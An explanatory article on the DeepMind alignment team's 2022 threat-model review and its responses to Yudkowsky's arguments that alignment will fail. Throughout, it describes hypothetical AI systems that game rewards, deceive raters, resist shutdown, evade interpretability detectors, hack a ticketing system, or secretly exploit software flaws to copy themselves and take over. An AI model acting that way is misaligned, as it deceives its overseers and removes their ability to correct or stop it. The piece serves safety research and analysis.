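# The DeepMind alignment team's 2022 threat-model review and its answers to arguments that alignment will fail

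## The DeepMind alignment team and what it published in 2022

DeepMind is a London artificial intelligence company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. In 2022 its alignment team, a small group of researchers, worked on how to keep AI systems far more capable than those of the day from pursuing aims their makers never intended. The team had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The team wanted to prevent an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

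Between June and November 2022, members of the team published several essays and a research paper on how such a catastrophe might come about. Two pieces set out their opinions most fully. In August, eight members rated 43 arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had concluded that attempts to make AGI safe would very likely fail. In November, eight authors reviewed accounts of AI catastrophe and described the one they thought most likely.

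### The team and its task

Two teams did much of DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety: the Alignment Team, led by Rohin Shah, and the Scalable Alignment Team, led by Geoffrey Irving. A third group, led by Allan Dafoe, worked on strategy and governance. Victoria Krakovna estimated that the two technical teams had about 20 to 25 full-time staff in total. She was a research scientist on the Alignment Team and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology.

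The Alignment Team defined its task narrowly, as avoiding failures of "intent alignment", in which an AI system knowingly acts against the wishes of its designers. A taxi driver who deliberately takes a longer route to raise the fare fails in this sense, but one who gets lost does not. An aligned system, on this definition, tries to do what its designers want. The definition excludes honest mistakes, however serious, and harm done by people using an obedient system.

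The Scalable Alignment Team worked on cases where people struggle to know what they want from a system or to tell whether they got it. Its main idea in 2022 was to have AI systems criticize one another. In a scheme called debate, two systems argue before a human judge and training rewards the winner, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. Very roughly, the Alignment Team looked for approaches, and the Scalable Alignment Team tried to make the most promising ones work on the strongest models available.

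The Alignment Team ran many small projects and had no common agenda. Anyone proposing a project had to explain how it would reduce existential risk, and had to win over a manager and enough colleagues to do the work. Members mostly judged by argument whether a technique would still work on far stronger systems. They knew that this let them move faster but gave them less empirical feedback. As a result, most of what they published in 2022 is reasoning about systems that nobody had built. In May, the team's projects already included a study of arguments about how hard alignment is, as well as experiments meant to produce systems that learn the wrong goal. Both lines of work had led to publications by October.

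Krakovna wrote in answer to a question that the alignment team had no power to shut down a project, though it could make recommendations and contribute to decisions. In a worked example about another organization's influence, she used an illustrative, unmeasured figure of 20 per cent for the chance that an alignment team at a company such as DeepMind or OpenAI influences the company. She also placed DeepMind's alignment staff in the "fairly hard" category from an outside overview of the field, which meant a probability of catastrophe between 10 and 50 per cent.

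### The basic concepts

A threat model is an account of how AI leads to catastrophe. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, slides he marked as his personal views, Shah divided this account into a development model, which describes how people build AGI, and a risk model, which describes how that AGI then does harm. He considered the development model crucial for making safety techniques apply to real systems, and the risk model important for finding those techniques. He also thought the field did not yet have compelling examples of either model.

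Several of the other terms depend on how developers make large language models. They first train a neural network to predict text, much of it from the internet. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's outputs, and developers train it further to make the highly rated kind more likely. In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Richard Ngo (2022) started from these two steps to explain how an AGI might come to have undesirable goals.

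Specification gaming is undesired behaviour that arises because the feedback in training rewarded the wrong outputs. A cook whose diners judge only from photographs, for example, learns to make food that looks splendid but has no taste. Google DeepMind (2025), formed when DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023, gives the example of an AI system asked to book cinema tickets. The AI hacks into the ticketing system and takes seats that other people already hold, a solution the user may never have thought to rule out.

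Even with correct feedback, a system can learn an unintended goal and pursue it competently in new situations. The team calls this goal misgeneralization. For example, a new employee follows a colleague from the station to the office each morning and always arrives on time. One day the colleague has a dentist's appointment, and the employee walks to the dentist without a wrong turn. Every earlier morning had rewarded the right result, but the employee had learned to follow the colleague. This differs from the more familiar kind of failure, in which a system breaks down in unfamiliar surroundings.

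*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the team's research paper, describes an agent trained in a simulated world to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, accompanied by a guide that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it even though it lost reward by doing so. In another experiment, they gave a language model sample dialogues in which it asks for the values of unknown letters and then works out a sum. Given a sum with no letters, the model still asked "What's 6?" These examples are simple and harmless, but they show that correct feedback does not determine which goal a system learns. They leave open whether a much stronger system would learn a dangerous one.

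The two failures need different fixes. Better feedback on the same training examples can fix specification gaming, but it could not have helped the agent with the coloured spheres, whose feedback was already right. That agent needed training in which the guide was sometimes wrong. The November review later turned the distinction between them into a formal test for sorting accounts of catastrophe.

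Neither failure is a catastrophe in itself. In *Clarifying AI X-risk*, Kenton, Shah, Lindner and colleagues (2022) explain that a system with a wrong goal can become dangerous by seeking power, because power gives it more options for achieving whatever goal it has. Someone who wants to open a bakery and someone who wants to sail round the world both begin by saving money. A system could likewise seek money, computing resources or influence without wanting power for its own sake or bearing people any ill will. Kenton and colleagues call the system misaligned if its goal is not the one its designers intended, and they note that one could measure it against its users' wishes instead.

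People would presumably try to correct an AI system if they saw it seeking power, but a deceptively aligned system would show them no sign of this. Such a system is misaligned but behaves well in training because it expects this to serve its own goal later, much as an employee who dislikes the firm's rules may follow them all until probation ends. To do this, it would need to know that it is an AI, how its training works and when people are watching, which researchers call situational awareness. Google DeepMind describes the danger as a system that becomes aware that its goals conflict with human instructions and deliberately tries to bypass the safety measures. This description does not mention training, which is central to the 2022 usage.

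Good behaviour is weak evidence that an employee on probation is loyal, since a disloyal one would behave the same way. The employer would learn more from the employee's private diary. Interpretability researchers try to get something like that diary by examining a neural network's internals to work out what it represents and computes, so that people need not rely on its outputs alone.

### The order of publication

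Yudkowsky published his list of 43 arguments early in June 2022, and the team began posting responses within the month. Krakovna, who writes online as Vika, collected the team's posts in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022). Most of the posts appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place.

Ramana Kumar wrote the first post, which covered one claim from the list, that an AI system's capabilities will carry over to new situations further than its alignment does. Kumar did not think Yudkowsky or his colleague Nate Soares had argued for the claim in much detail, so he collected arguments for and against it, which he said took a few hours, and invited readers to add more. Four of the six people he thanked for help, Krakovna, Shah, Vikrant Varma and Mary Phuong, also signed other posts in the series.

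In August the team examined Soares's prediction of a "sharp left turn", in which AI capabilities will at some point generalize widely while alignment methods stop working. Four members broke the prediction into separate claims and proposed mechanisms for how it might come true. About six hours later on the same day, Krakovna posted the survey, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), which covered every argument on Yudkowsky's list in order. It received 395 points from LessWrong readers, the most of any item in the collection, compared with 127 for *Clarifying AI X-risk*.

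In October the team published its paper on goal misgeneralization, the only piece in the sequence based on experiments. The two posts of the review followed on 1 November. The longer, "Threat Model Literature Review", goes through the existing accounts one at a time, and the shorter, "Clarifying AI X-risk", gives the classification and the authors' own consensus. The year's series ended on 25 November with a second post on the sharp left turn, about how alignment techniques might apply to it.

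| Date in 2022 | Publication | Named authors |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June | "Will Capabilities Generalise More?" | Kumar |
| 12 August | "Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1" | Krakovna, Varma, Kumar, Phuong |
| 12 August | *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* | Krakovna, on behalf of eight unnamed respondents |
| 4 October | *Goal Misgeneralization* | Shah, Krakovna, Varma and Kenton, among others |
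| 1 November | "Threat Model Literature Review" and *Clarifying AI X-risk* | Kenton, Shah, Lindner, Varma, Krakovna, Phuong, Kumar, Catt |
| 25 November | "Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 2" | Krakovna, Varma, Kumar, Shah |

The eight respondents gave their ratings more than two months before the consensus account appeared, so the survey cannot be treated as an assessment of that account. The posts are also not independent of one another. Everyone who signed either of the sharp left turn posts also signed the review, and several had spent the summer on Yudkowsky's and Soares's arguments before they wrote down their own threat model.

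### Whose views the documents express

The review's eight named authors say they speak for "some of DeepMind's AGI safety team". The consensus they describe is agreement within that group, and they also note where its members differed.

The survey gives the opinions of eight people on the Alignment Team without attribution. Krakovna's post carries a disclaimer that these opinions do not represent DeepMind as a whole or its broader community of safety researchers. Each row of the published tables is ordered from agreement to disagreement, so a column does not correspond to one person. Readers outside the team can count how many respondents rejected a given argument, but they cannot tell whether the same people rejected the next one, so they cannot reconstruct any member's overall position.

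Both documents involve eight people, but neither gives grounds for assuming they are the same eight. Eight is a minority of the 20 to 25 staff Krakovna counted across the two teams, and the Scalable Alignment Team did not take part in the survey as a team.

DeepMind as a company endorsed neither document. The judgements about how AI might end in catastrophe, and about whether Yudkowsky was right, were those of the individuals who made them. The company did put its name to the October research on goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns the wrong goal from correct rewards. It published an explanation for a general audience on its own website, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022).

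## The argument that alignment will very likely fail

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky called his 43 arguments a poorly organized list of rants, which he posted because he had several times failed to write a better one. Many of the arguments overlap, and he did not mark which depend on which. But most of them support his view that an AGI will become strong enough to kill everyone, that its developers will have one chance to get its goals right, and that no method they know gives them much hope of succeeding.

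He would have accepted an AGI that could carry out some enormous engineering task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thought the field was not on course to build even that. He wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he expected an AGI to kill them before they could write that textbook by trial and error.

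Yudkowsky took two ideas for granted. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so becoming more intelligent does not make a system kind. Instrumental convergence is the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Together, they imply that a powerful system with almost any goal has a reason to get rid of people, who use resources and might switch it off.

### A stronger opponent and a single attempt

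Yudkowsky thinks AI can exceed human ability. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from, and within about a day it had surpassed everything people had worked out about the game. He also thinks AI need not learn as slowly as people do. A yes-or-no observation can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty observations, far fewer than people need, could in principle single out one hypothesis among a million.

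Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently capable system could overpower humanity through an ordinary internet connection. In his example, the system orders proteins by email, pays an unsuspecting person to mix them, and so obtains the beginnings of a molecular factory that needs no human help. In *On AGI Ruin* (2022), a point-by-point response to Yudkowsky's list, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that readers who dislike this example can ignore it. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent system that can talk to people wins, and that the only question is how intelligent it must be. Neither writer gives a figure, though this threshold determines how many weaker systems people will be able to study first.

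If a misaligned system can kill everyone, the first system with that power has to be aligned, because nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky attributed most of the danger to this lack of a second chance. He returned to the point in 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. One of his examples is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which worked on Mars for six years. Its engineers built it to receive software updates by radio in case they needed to fix it from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact.

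A repair channel can fix only the errors that leave the channel itself working. Developers who plan to correct a misaligned AGI after they switch it on depend on such a channel, and an AGI that resisted correction would break it.

In the comments on *Irretrievability*, readers collected earlier objections from the researchers Paul Christiano, Sam Marks and Joe Carlsmith, who had all pointed out that people also learn from failures that kill nobody. Christiano thought Yudkowsky often slid from "the critical attempt must succeed" to "earlier experiments teach us nothing". Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had never denied the value of experiments and doubted only that people would learn enough from them. His original argument supports the defenders, since he grants in it that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. But as one commenter noted, the dispute is then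 about how much of what people learn from weak systems still holds for strong ones, and space probes cannot settle that question.

### From safe training to dangerous use

Developers have to train an AGI in conditions where a misaligned system would be harmless, because they cannot teach it not to kill people by letting it try and marking the result as wrong. They then have to rely on what it learned carrying over to conditions where a misaligned system would be harmful. Machine learning researchers call such a change in conditions a distributional shift.

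A modest AGI that only faced situations like those in its training would avoid the problem, but Yudkowsky thought it would be useless for the task he had in mind. Nobody can train a system on a million failed attempts at a huge real-world intervention, so a system that succeeds at one must have skills that generalize far beyond its training, and its alignment has to generalize just as far.

He gave several reasons to expect that it would not. A more intelligent system has more options, including some its developers never considered. Overthrowing them becomes a real option only when the system is strong enough to succeed, and a toy setting can only imitate that option. Rapid gains in ability might also break many safeguards at once, before anyone had repaired the first.

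Researchers could try to provoke these problems early, in systems too weak to do harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this would help if they foresaw all the problems, reproduced them all, and found fixes that still worked on the stronger system, but he doubted they would. As an illustration, he guessed that deception of the developers comes about halfway through the order in which the problems appear, which would mean that about half of them show up only after it.

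Mowshowitz objected to using deception as the example. He wrote that people deceive one another constantly, and even dogs and cats do it, so researchers should be able to observe it in fairly weak systems. He worried more about problems that arise in neither people nor weak AI, because human researchers would find them hard to imagine.

### The analogy with evolution

Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to lower a number called the loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the ones they want. Yudkowsky argues that even a lot of this training need not produce a system that wants what the developers were measuring, and he cites the human species as evidence.

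Natural selection favoured our ancestors by one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, including through its relatives. It produced people who eat because they are hungry and have sex because they enjoy it. People are now clever enough to understand genetic fitness and could pursue it directly, but they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

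Yudkowsky uses the analogy to argue that even intense selection on a simple, exact criterion can produce a general intelligence that does not care about the criterion. He also uses it to argue that this failure can appear late. By his account, people still served genetic fitness well enough when they took up farming, some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. Their behaviour diverged from it only later, with a burst of technology that included contraception. Anyone who had checked earlier would have found that behaviour matched the criterion well.

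A single case can show that something happens, but it is weak evidence of how often. Yudkowsky replies that human evolution is the only known case in which optimization has produced general intelligence, so it should count for more than any number of cases without that feature. His colleague Soares concedes that developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee the trouble and adjust their training. The analogy refutes the assumption that training a system for a goal gives it that goal, but it doesn't show how a careful developer would fare.

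Getting the system to want exactly what training rewards would not be enough either. Human raters make predictable mistakes, and a system that learns to please them also learns to exploit those mistakes. It could also earn perfect ratings by deceiving the raters or taking control of whatever records their verdict. Yudkowsky thought there was no known way to aim a system at things in the world rather than at the signals it receives. For example, if the reward depends on what a webcam shows, the system can do anything outside the camera's view and still be rewarded.

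The DeepMind team would call the condom example goal misgeneralization, and would call taking over the ratings the most extreme form of specification gaming.

### Correction and inspection

Developers could tolerate slightly wrong goals in a system that let them correct it. Researchers call this willingness to be corrected corrigibility. Yudkowsky thought it conflicted with consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing among plans by predicting and scoring their outcomes. For example, a robot that scores plans by whether the coffee arrives will give a low score to any plan in which someone switches it off on the way, because it could not then finish the delivery. The same would be true of almost any other task, even if the robot had no fear of death.

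Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had looked for a coherent formula describing an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to make them do so, and had not found one. An agent that scores being shut down below finishing its task has a reason to prevent shutdown, and one that scores it higher has a reason to cause it. Yudkowsky compared the problem to getting a system that has learned arithmetic to hold that 222 + 222 = 555. Training might preserve the exception for familiar sums, but everything else the system has learned about numbers conflicts with it.

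The alternative is an AGI with goals so good that nobody ever needs to correct it. Yudkowsky thought this was even less promising, because human values are too complicated to convey on a first attempt.

The remaining option is inspection, and he objected to each form of it. If people can follow every consequence of an AGI's plan before it acts, he argued, the AGI is weaker than they are in that field and cannot do what they need it for. Someone from the thirteenth century could see the full design of an air conditioner and still not know why the air comes out cold. Watching the system's behaviour is no safer, since the system may be deceptively aligned. Its words, like a person's, may reveal only part of its thinking.

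People could also look inside the network, but in 2022 Yudkowsky saw only "giant inscrutable matrices" there. He expected the thoughts in them to be alien even to someone who could read them. If researchers built a detector for hostile plans and then trained the system not to set it off, the training would partly reduce hostile plans and partly produce ones that the detector misses.

Even with a reliable warning, developers would know only that they shouldn't run a particular system, not how to build a safe one, and a less careful rival might go ahead. This last objection is weaker than the others. One commenter on *Irretrievability* put much of their remaining hope in interpretability because it could let people catch a disaster in time, making it an ordinary failure. Such a warning would be very valuable if the people who received it could also stop everyone else from going ahead.

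### Why a weak system does not end the danger

Yudkowsky thought AI developers could not prevent catastrophe by holding back. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better methods. He estimated that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Even if every large company held back, smaller ones would eventually develop the same ability. Restraint would only delay the danger unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide.

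A safe but weak AI does not change this. He compared it to a sponge, which is also safe but does not stop another company from building an AGI six months later. The first developers would therefore need to perform a pivotal act, a single action powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. His usual example was destroying all the world's GPUs, which he said he did not advocate and mentioned only to convey how much power such an act would take. A system with that much power could also kill everyone, so developers would have to align it first. He concluded that there are no "pivotal weak acts", because people could probably already perform any action easy enough for a harmless AI.

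Mowshowitz reduced the list to ten claims. He found the claim that AGI would spread rapidly to other developers the least convincing, and he thought it mattered a great deal. Building an AGI might take an insight or a team skill that rivals cannot quickly copy or steal. People have often left discoveries unused for years or ignored inventors who tried to explain them. He was also less sure that no weak pivotal act exists. Someone who had thought of one would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of public suggestions is weak evidence that none exists.

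### The sharp left turn

Yudkowsky claims in arguments 21 and 22 on his list that capabilities carry over to new situations further than alignment does. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares based his prediction of a "sharp left turn" on this claim. He expects that a team will eventually train a system that generalizes well enough to master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, much as humans reached the moon without having evolved for rocketry. He expects the system's alignment to prove shallow and fail at that same point.

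His explanation depends on the idea of an attractor, a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points, as rain falling anywhere in a valley ends up in the same river. Many kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately, because one simple structure underlies those lessons. A system with false beliefs also makes bad predictions, and training then corrects the beliefs.

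Nothing similar happens to a goal that earns good ratings in every training case but leads to different outcomes elsewhere. Soares calls the goal a "free parameter", since a system can think equally well in pursuit of almost any goal. Growing ability also works against whatever alignment there was. A system that reasons better will see more clearly that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, and this reason to avoid shutdown then competes with the habits its trainers gave it.

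Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains a system in many games and simulations to pursue objectives that people describe in English. The system learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and to give good answers to moral dilemmas. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities begin to generalize. The training that taught it not to fool itself about bad news continues to work, because accurate beliefs help with any goal. But the training that taught it to accept shutdown fails, and it starts to deceive the staff when that is useful. Its abilities could generalize this way without it rewriting its own code. Soares has in mind the kind of intelligence that people have and chimpanzees lack, and people achieved a great deal without redesigning their brains.

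He says a language model's good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, because he expects systems to improve on such measures before the turn. He might change his mind if he gained a technical understanding of intelligence, or if he saw systems pass certain thresholds of ability without a turn, though he cannot say which thresholds. He admits that people who doubt him now are likely to keep doubting until it is too late. He calls this inconvenient, and it also makes the prediction hard to test.

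The attractor explains why abilities should converge. It shows that capability does not determine a system's goals, but training still might, and OpenMind's training clearly had some effect. Soares must therefore also claim that this effect will not survive the change, and he supports that claim with the pressure to avoid shutdown and the human example. In August of that year, members of the DeepMind team examined this claim.

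### Which premises carry the conclusion

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Carlsmith criticized one of the book's central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). An earlier restatement is more useful for seeing which claims the conclusion depends on. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked for a version with premises and a conclusion, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) in response. He presented it as his own attempt, which Yudkowsky and Soares would not necessarily endorse.

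Bensinger writes about AI that can reason across the hard sciences as well as people can. His first three premises are that, by default, such systems will want to kill everyone if they do not value human survival, that they will not value it, and that early ones will be powerful enough to succeed. The fourth is that these defaults make catastrophe very likely unless a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination comes first, and the fifth is that no such breakthrough will come in time.

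Yudkowsky's longer chain has more places where it could break:

| Step | Arguments on the list | What follows if the step is false |
|---|---|---|
| An AGI could overpower humanity | 1, 2 | People survive a misaligned AGI and can try again |
| Alignment from safe training does not carry over | 10–14, 16–22 | Ordinary training and testing may be enough |
| Corrigibility fails | 23, 24 | People can repair an AGI with the wrong goals |
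| Inspection cannot make up the difference | 25–33 | People catch a misaligned AGI before it acts |
| No weak system or agreement stops rival developers | 4–7 | Developers can wait until they know more |

Argument 3, that there is only one critical attempt, is not in the table because it follows from the first step. The conclusion depends on all five steps, because each of the last four rules out a way people could survive even if the first step is true.

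Other parts of the list make matters worse, but the argument does not depend on them. The molecular factory is only an example. Rapid progress would leave less time to react, but slow progress would not save anyone if the decisive problems appeared only in dangerous systems. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky points out that German battalions crossed into France one after another in 1940, but the French still had no time to rebuild their defences.

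Yudkowsky believes that people could solve alignment with enough time and enough attempts, so he needs some reason to think they will not solve it soon. The complaints in arguments 37 to 43, that the field has no plan and makes little real progress, are a large part of that reason. They correspond to Bensinger's fifth premise.

Bensinger also saw that someone could accept his first three premises as "strong defaults" and still deny that together they make catastrophe very likely. He replied that he could state the argument in probabilities, or define "strong default" as strong enough for that conclusion to follow. The definition would make the fourth premise true, but it would also make the first three harder to establish. As an illustration, suppose a reader gives each of the three an 80 per cent chance of being true and treats them as independent. The chance that all three are true is then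 51 per cent. If the fifth premise also gets 80 per cent, the figure drops to 41 per cent, which is within the 10 to 50 per cent range where Krakovna placed DeepMind's alignment staff.

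## How the review classified ten accounts of AI catastrophe

Yudkowsky's list was one of many published arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, but the writers disagreed about how. Some expected a single system to seize power, while others expected people to gradually lose control to an economy that machines run. The DeepMind review of November 2022 compares ten of these accounts, and its longer post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, lists the strengths and weaknesses of each. The ten include the prediction of a sharp left turn by Yudkowsky's colleague Soares, but not Yudkowsky's list.

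The DeepMind team sorted the accounts by technical cause and by path to catastrophe. The technical cause can be specification gaming, goal misgeneralization or both. The path to catastrophe is either a misaligned system that seeks power or an interaction among many systems that people cannot easily stop. Half of the accounts combine both causes with power-seeking. The team considered only the most popular writings in which the main source of risk is technical, so it left out catastrophes that come mainly from people's bad decisions about how to use AI.

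### The test for the technical cause

*Clarifying AI X-risk* bases its test on a distinction machine learning researchers commonly make between mistakes on the training data and mistakes in new situations. A failure counts as specification gaming if developers gave bad feedback on the training data. The paper defines good feedback as rewarding exactly the outputs a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the system competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation.

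Under this test, whether feedback is good depends on the system's outputs, not its motives. Suppose a system writes excellent software in training only because it wants its developers to trust it. When they reward the software, they give good feedback, since a well-motivated system would have written the same thing. If the system later turns on them, the failure is goal misgeneralization. If the definition also required good motives, the same rewards would be bad feedback and the same catastrophe would be specification gaming.

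The DeepMind team admitted that a single piece of bad feedback among a huge number of good ones is enough to make a failure specification gaming, even if it made no difference to what the system learned. In millions of ratings, somebody will give a wrong one by mistake, so a strict reader would have to classify almost every real failure as specification gaming. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo asks instead whether the main cause was incorrect rewards or the system's inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. His version lets the reader ignore the mistaken rating, but it requires a judgement about causes, and a failure with slightly wrong rewards and slightly poor generalization may have no main cause.

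A commenter on the post doubted that good feedback could exist, because people can only reward what they observe, and a system could fake the observations or change something out of view. Any reward based on observations will therefore also reward some outputs that a well-motivated AI would never choose. Yudkowsky makes the same point with his webcam example.

One author replied that requiring a process to give the right reward in every possible situation was far too strict, and that he was not trying to build such a process. He said a more practical aim was a reward that reflects everything the AI system itself knows.

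This reply preserves the definition, but the definition is still often hard to apply to real systems. A writer imagining a future catastrophe can stipulate that the feedback was good, but developers of a real system often couldn't tell, because they could have rewarded bad outputs without noticing the faults.

### Carlsmith's six probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) divides the argument into six claims and gives each a probability. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them achieve those objectives.

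In a talk on the report, Carlsmith described two obstacles to giving such a system the right objectives. First, developers have to use a proxy, such as a score out of ten given by a person. A system much cleverer than that person might get a ten by deceiving them or, in an extreme case, by seizing their arm and pressing the button. Second, developers search for a system that performs well, but a system can perform well without aiming to, just as evolution produced people who do not aim to spread their genes. The first obstacle leads to specification gaming and the second to goal misgeneralization, so his account belongs under both causes.

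Each probability in the table assumes that the claims above it are true. The last column is the product up to that point.

| Claim, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
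| Some deployed systems seek power in such ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third claim only 40 per cent because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment. A system could hide its aims, but he thought this was a fairly specific behaviour and that developers would be looking for it. He gave the fifth claim 40 per cent because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from the end of human control. Much of the remaining doubt is about whether people can build such systems by 2070. Assuming they can raises the chance of catastrophe from about 5 to about 8 per cent.

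He called the figures unstable. With his lowest and highest plausible values, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He would also have added a point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six claims. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent but left the six original figures in place. The review, published six months later, still quotes the 5 per cent.

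The DeepMind team suspected that multiplying the probabilities in this way gives too low an answer. Few people are confident enough to give any claim nearly 100 per cent, so each additional claim lowers the product. Carlsmith had anticipated this and restated the argument in three claims, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to 4.6 per cent, close to his original result. But he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions, so the match is only weak evidence against the objection.

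The DeepMind team's main criticism was that Carlsmith has no development model. He does not explain how anyone would come to build the systems he describes, which makes it hard to turn his argument into concrete research questions.

### Shah's program search

Shah's account, which first appeared in the review, models AI development without assuming any particular training method. He replaces whatever method developers eventually use with a much cruder one. It starts with a neural network with random parameters θ and draws a small random change δ. If the network with parameters θ + δ does better on the training task than the old one, it replaces the old one. The procedure repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

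Real training methods find improvements far more efficiently. Shah's claim is that any method that leads to AGI will have similar safety properties to this crude search, as long as four conditions hold:

- the search is large
- feedback is frequent and informative
- the network can represent a wide range of programs
- the task is hard enough to require powerful abilities

He meant this to cover a much larger language model, a system trained on tens of thousands of tasks at once, and many agents learning together in a complex environment.

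A search like this keeps whatever works, and consequentialist reasoning works for many tasks. In its pure form, a consequentialist program lists every possible plan, uses a model of the world to predict each plan's outcome, scores the outcomes on some metric M, and carries out the plan with the highest score. M may differ from the standard developers used in training. No computer could list every plan, so Shah expects the network to learn only an approximation of this program. A key uncertainty for him is what the approximation would look like and whether it would still be dangerous.

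For the pure program, the metric M is dangerous if it is both misaligned, meaning that it differs significantly from how people would judge outcomes, and "resource-unbounded", meaning that a system with far more resources can score far higher. The number of paperclips in the world has both properties. Shah compares three plans for increasing it.

| Plan | Predicted result | Score on M |
|---|---|---|
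| Output the meaningless text "xpiqn" forever | No extra paperclips | About zero |
| Order paperclips with money from the designer's bank account | A million paperclips, after which the designers notice and switch the system off | A million |
| Obey people while secretly looking for an unknown software flaw, use it to spread copies to other data centres, make sure nobody can switch the system off, then make paperclips | More paperclips than any plan that people could interrupt | Astronomically large |

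The takeover has the highest score, so the program picks it. Neither the program nor M includes a term for power or deception, but plans that leave people in power score lower because those people would use the world's resources for something other than paperclips. The same comparison applies to any other metric with the two properties.

The argument would not work for every metric. If M were capped at a million paperclips and both the theft and the takeover were certain to succeed, the two would score the same. The argument therefore depends on training producing both a planner and a metric without such a cap.

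The DeepMind team pointed out that the takeover plan is much more complicated than the others, so a program that can consider only some plans is less likely to think of it. They answered that many dangerous plans are short to describe. They were less satisfied with the case that training would produce consequentialist reasoning at all, and wanted more argument for it. They also said the crude search leaves out so much about real training that it is hard to judge how likely the outcome is with current methods.

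### Other routes to a power-seeking system

Christiano starts from a similar search in *What failure looks like*, but focuses on systems that seek influence. Early in training, such a system has no influence, and the best way to gain some is to do what its overseers want, so it scores well and survives. He adds that many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, but only a narrow range would match what was intended. On the other hand, training changes systems gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by seeking influence.

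If influence-seekers survive training, Christiano expects them to be useful until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war or a natural disaster might then start a chain of failures that leaves these systems in control. The DeepMind team objected that he shows why a deceptive strategy would score well, but not why training would find one. They also asked why governments would not keep humans in charge of important decisions, such as military ones.

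In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagines a company that trains one model, Alex, with human feedback on tasks as different as writing software and writing novels. She assumes that companies race to build powerful models, that this kind of training is enough to produce a model that can advance science, and that they take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. Alex learns how its training works and how its human evaluators think. It can then earn more reward by appearing safe while deceiving them. Once many copies of Alex are doing scientific research and human control weakens, seizing power would let it pursue its goals without interference.

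The DeepMind team thought Cotra made a strong case under pessimistic but not implausible assumptions, and of the ten accounts, hers was closest to the scenario they judged most likely. They mainly criticized her presentation. For example, her company deploys huge numbers of copies at once, though it could do so in stages, and she does not always make clear which safety measures count as obvious.

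Ngo's account is similar, but he says more about which goals training would strengthen. Across many tasks, training would reward values that people want, such as honesty. It would also reward tricks such as sounding persuasive, and generally useful strategies such as acquiring resources. Overseers can train away these tricks and strategies while they can still detect them, but once the system can reason about its own training, it can hide them. Ngo describes three phases of training, and the DeepMind team saw no clear reason why they should come in that order. The team also thought Cotra might already have covered Ngo's argument in a better-written piece.

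The review puts Soares's sharp left turn under goal misgeneralization alone, because his main argument is that alignment techniques stop working in new conditions. The team acknowledged that specification gaming might also play a part. They found little direct argument for his claim beyond the comparison with human evolution.

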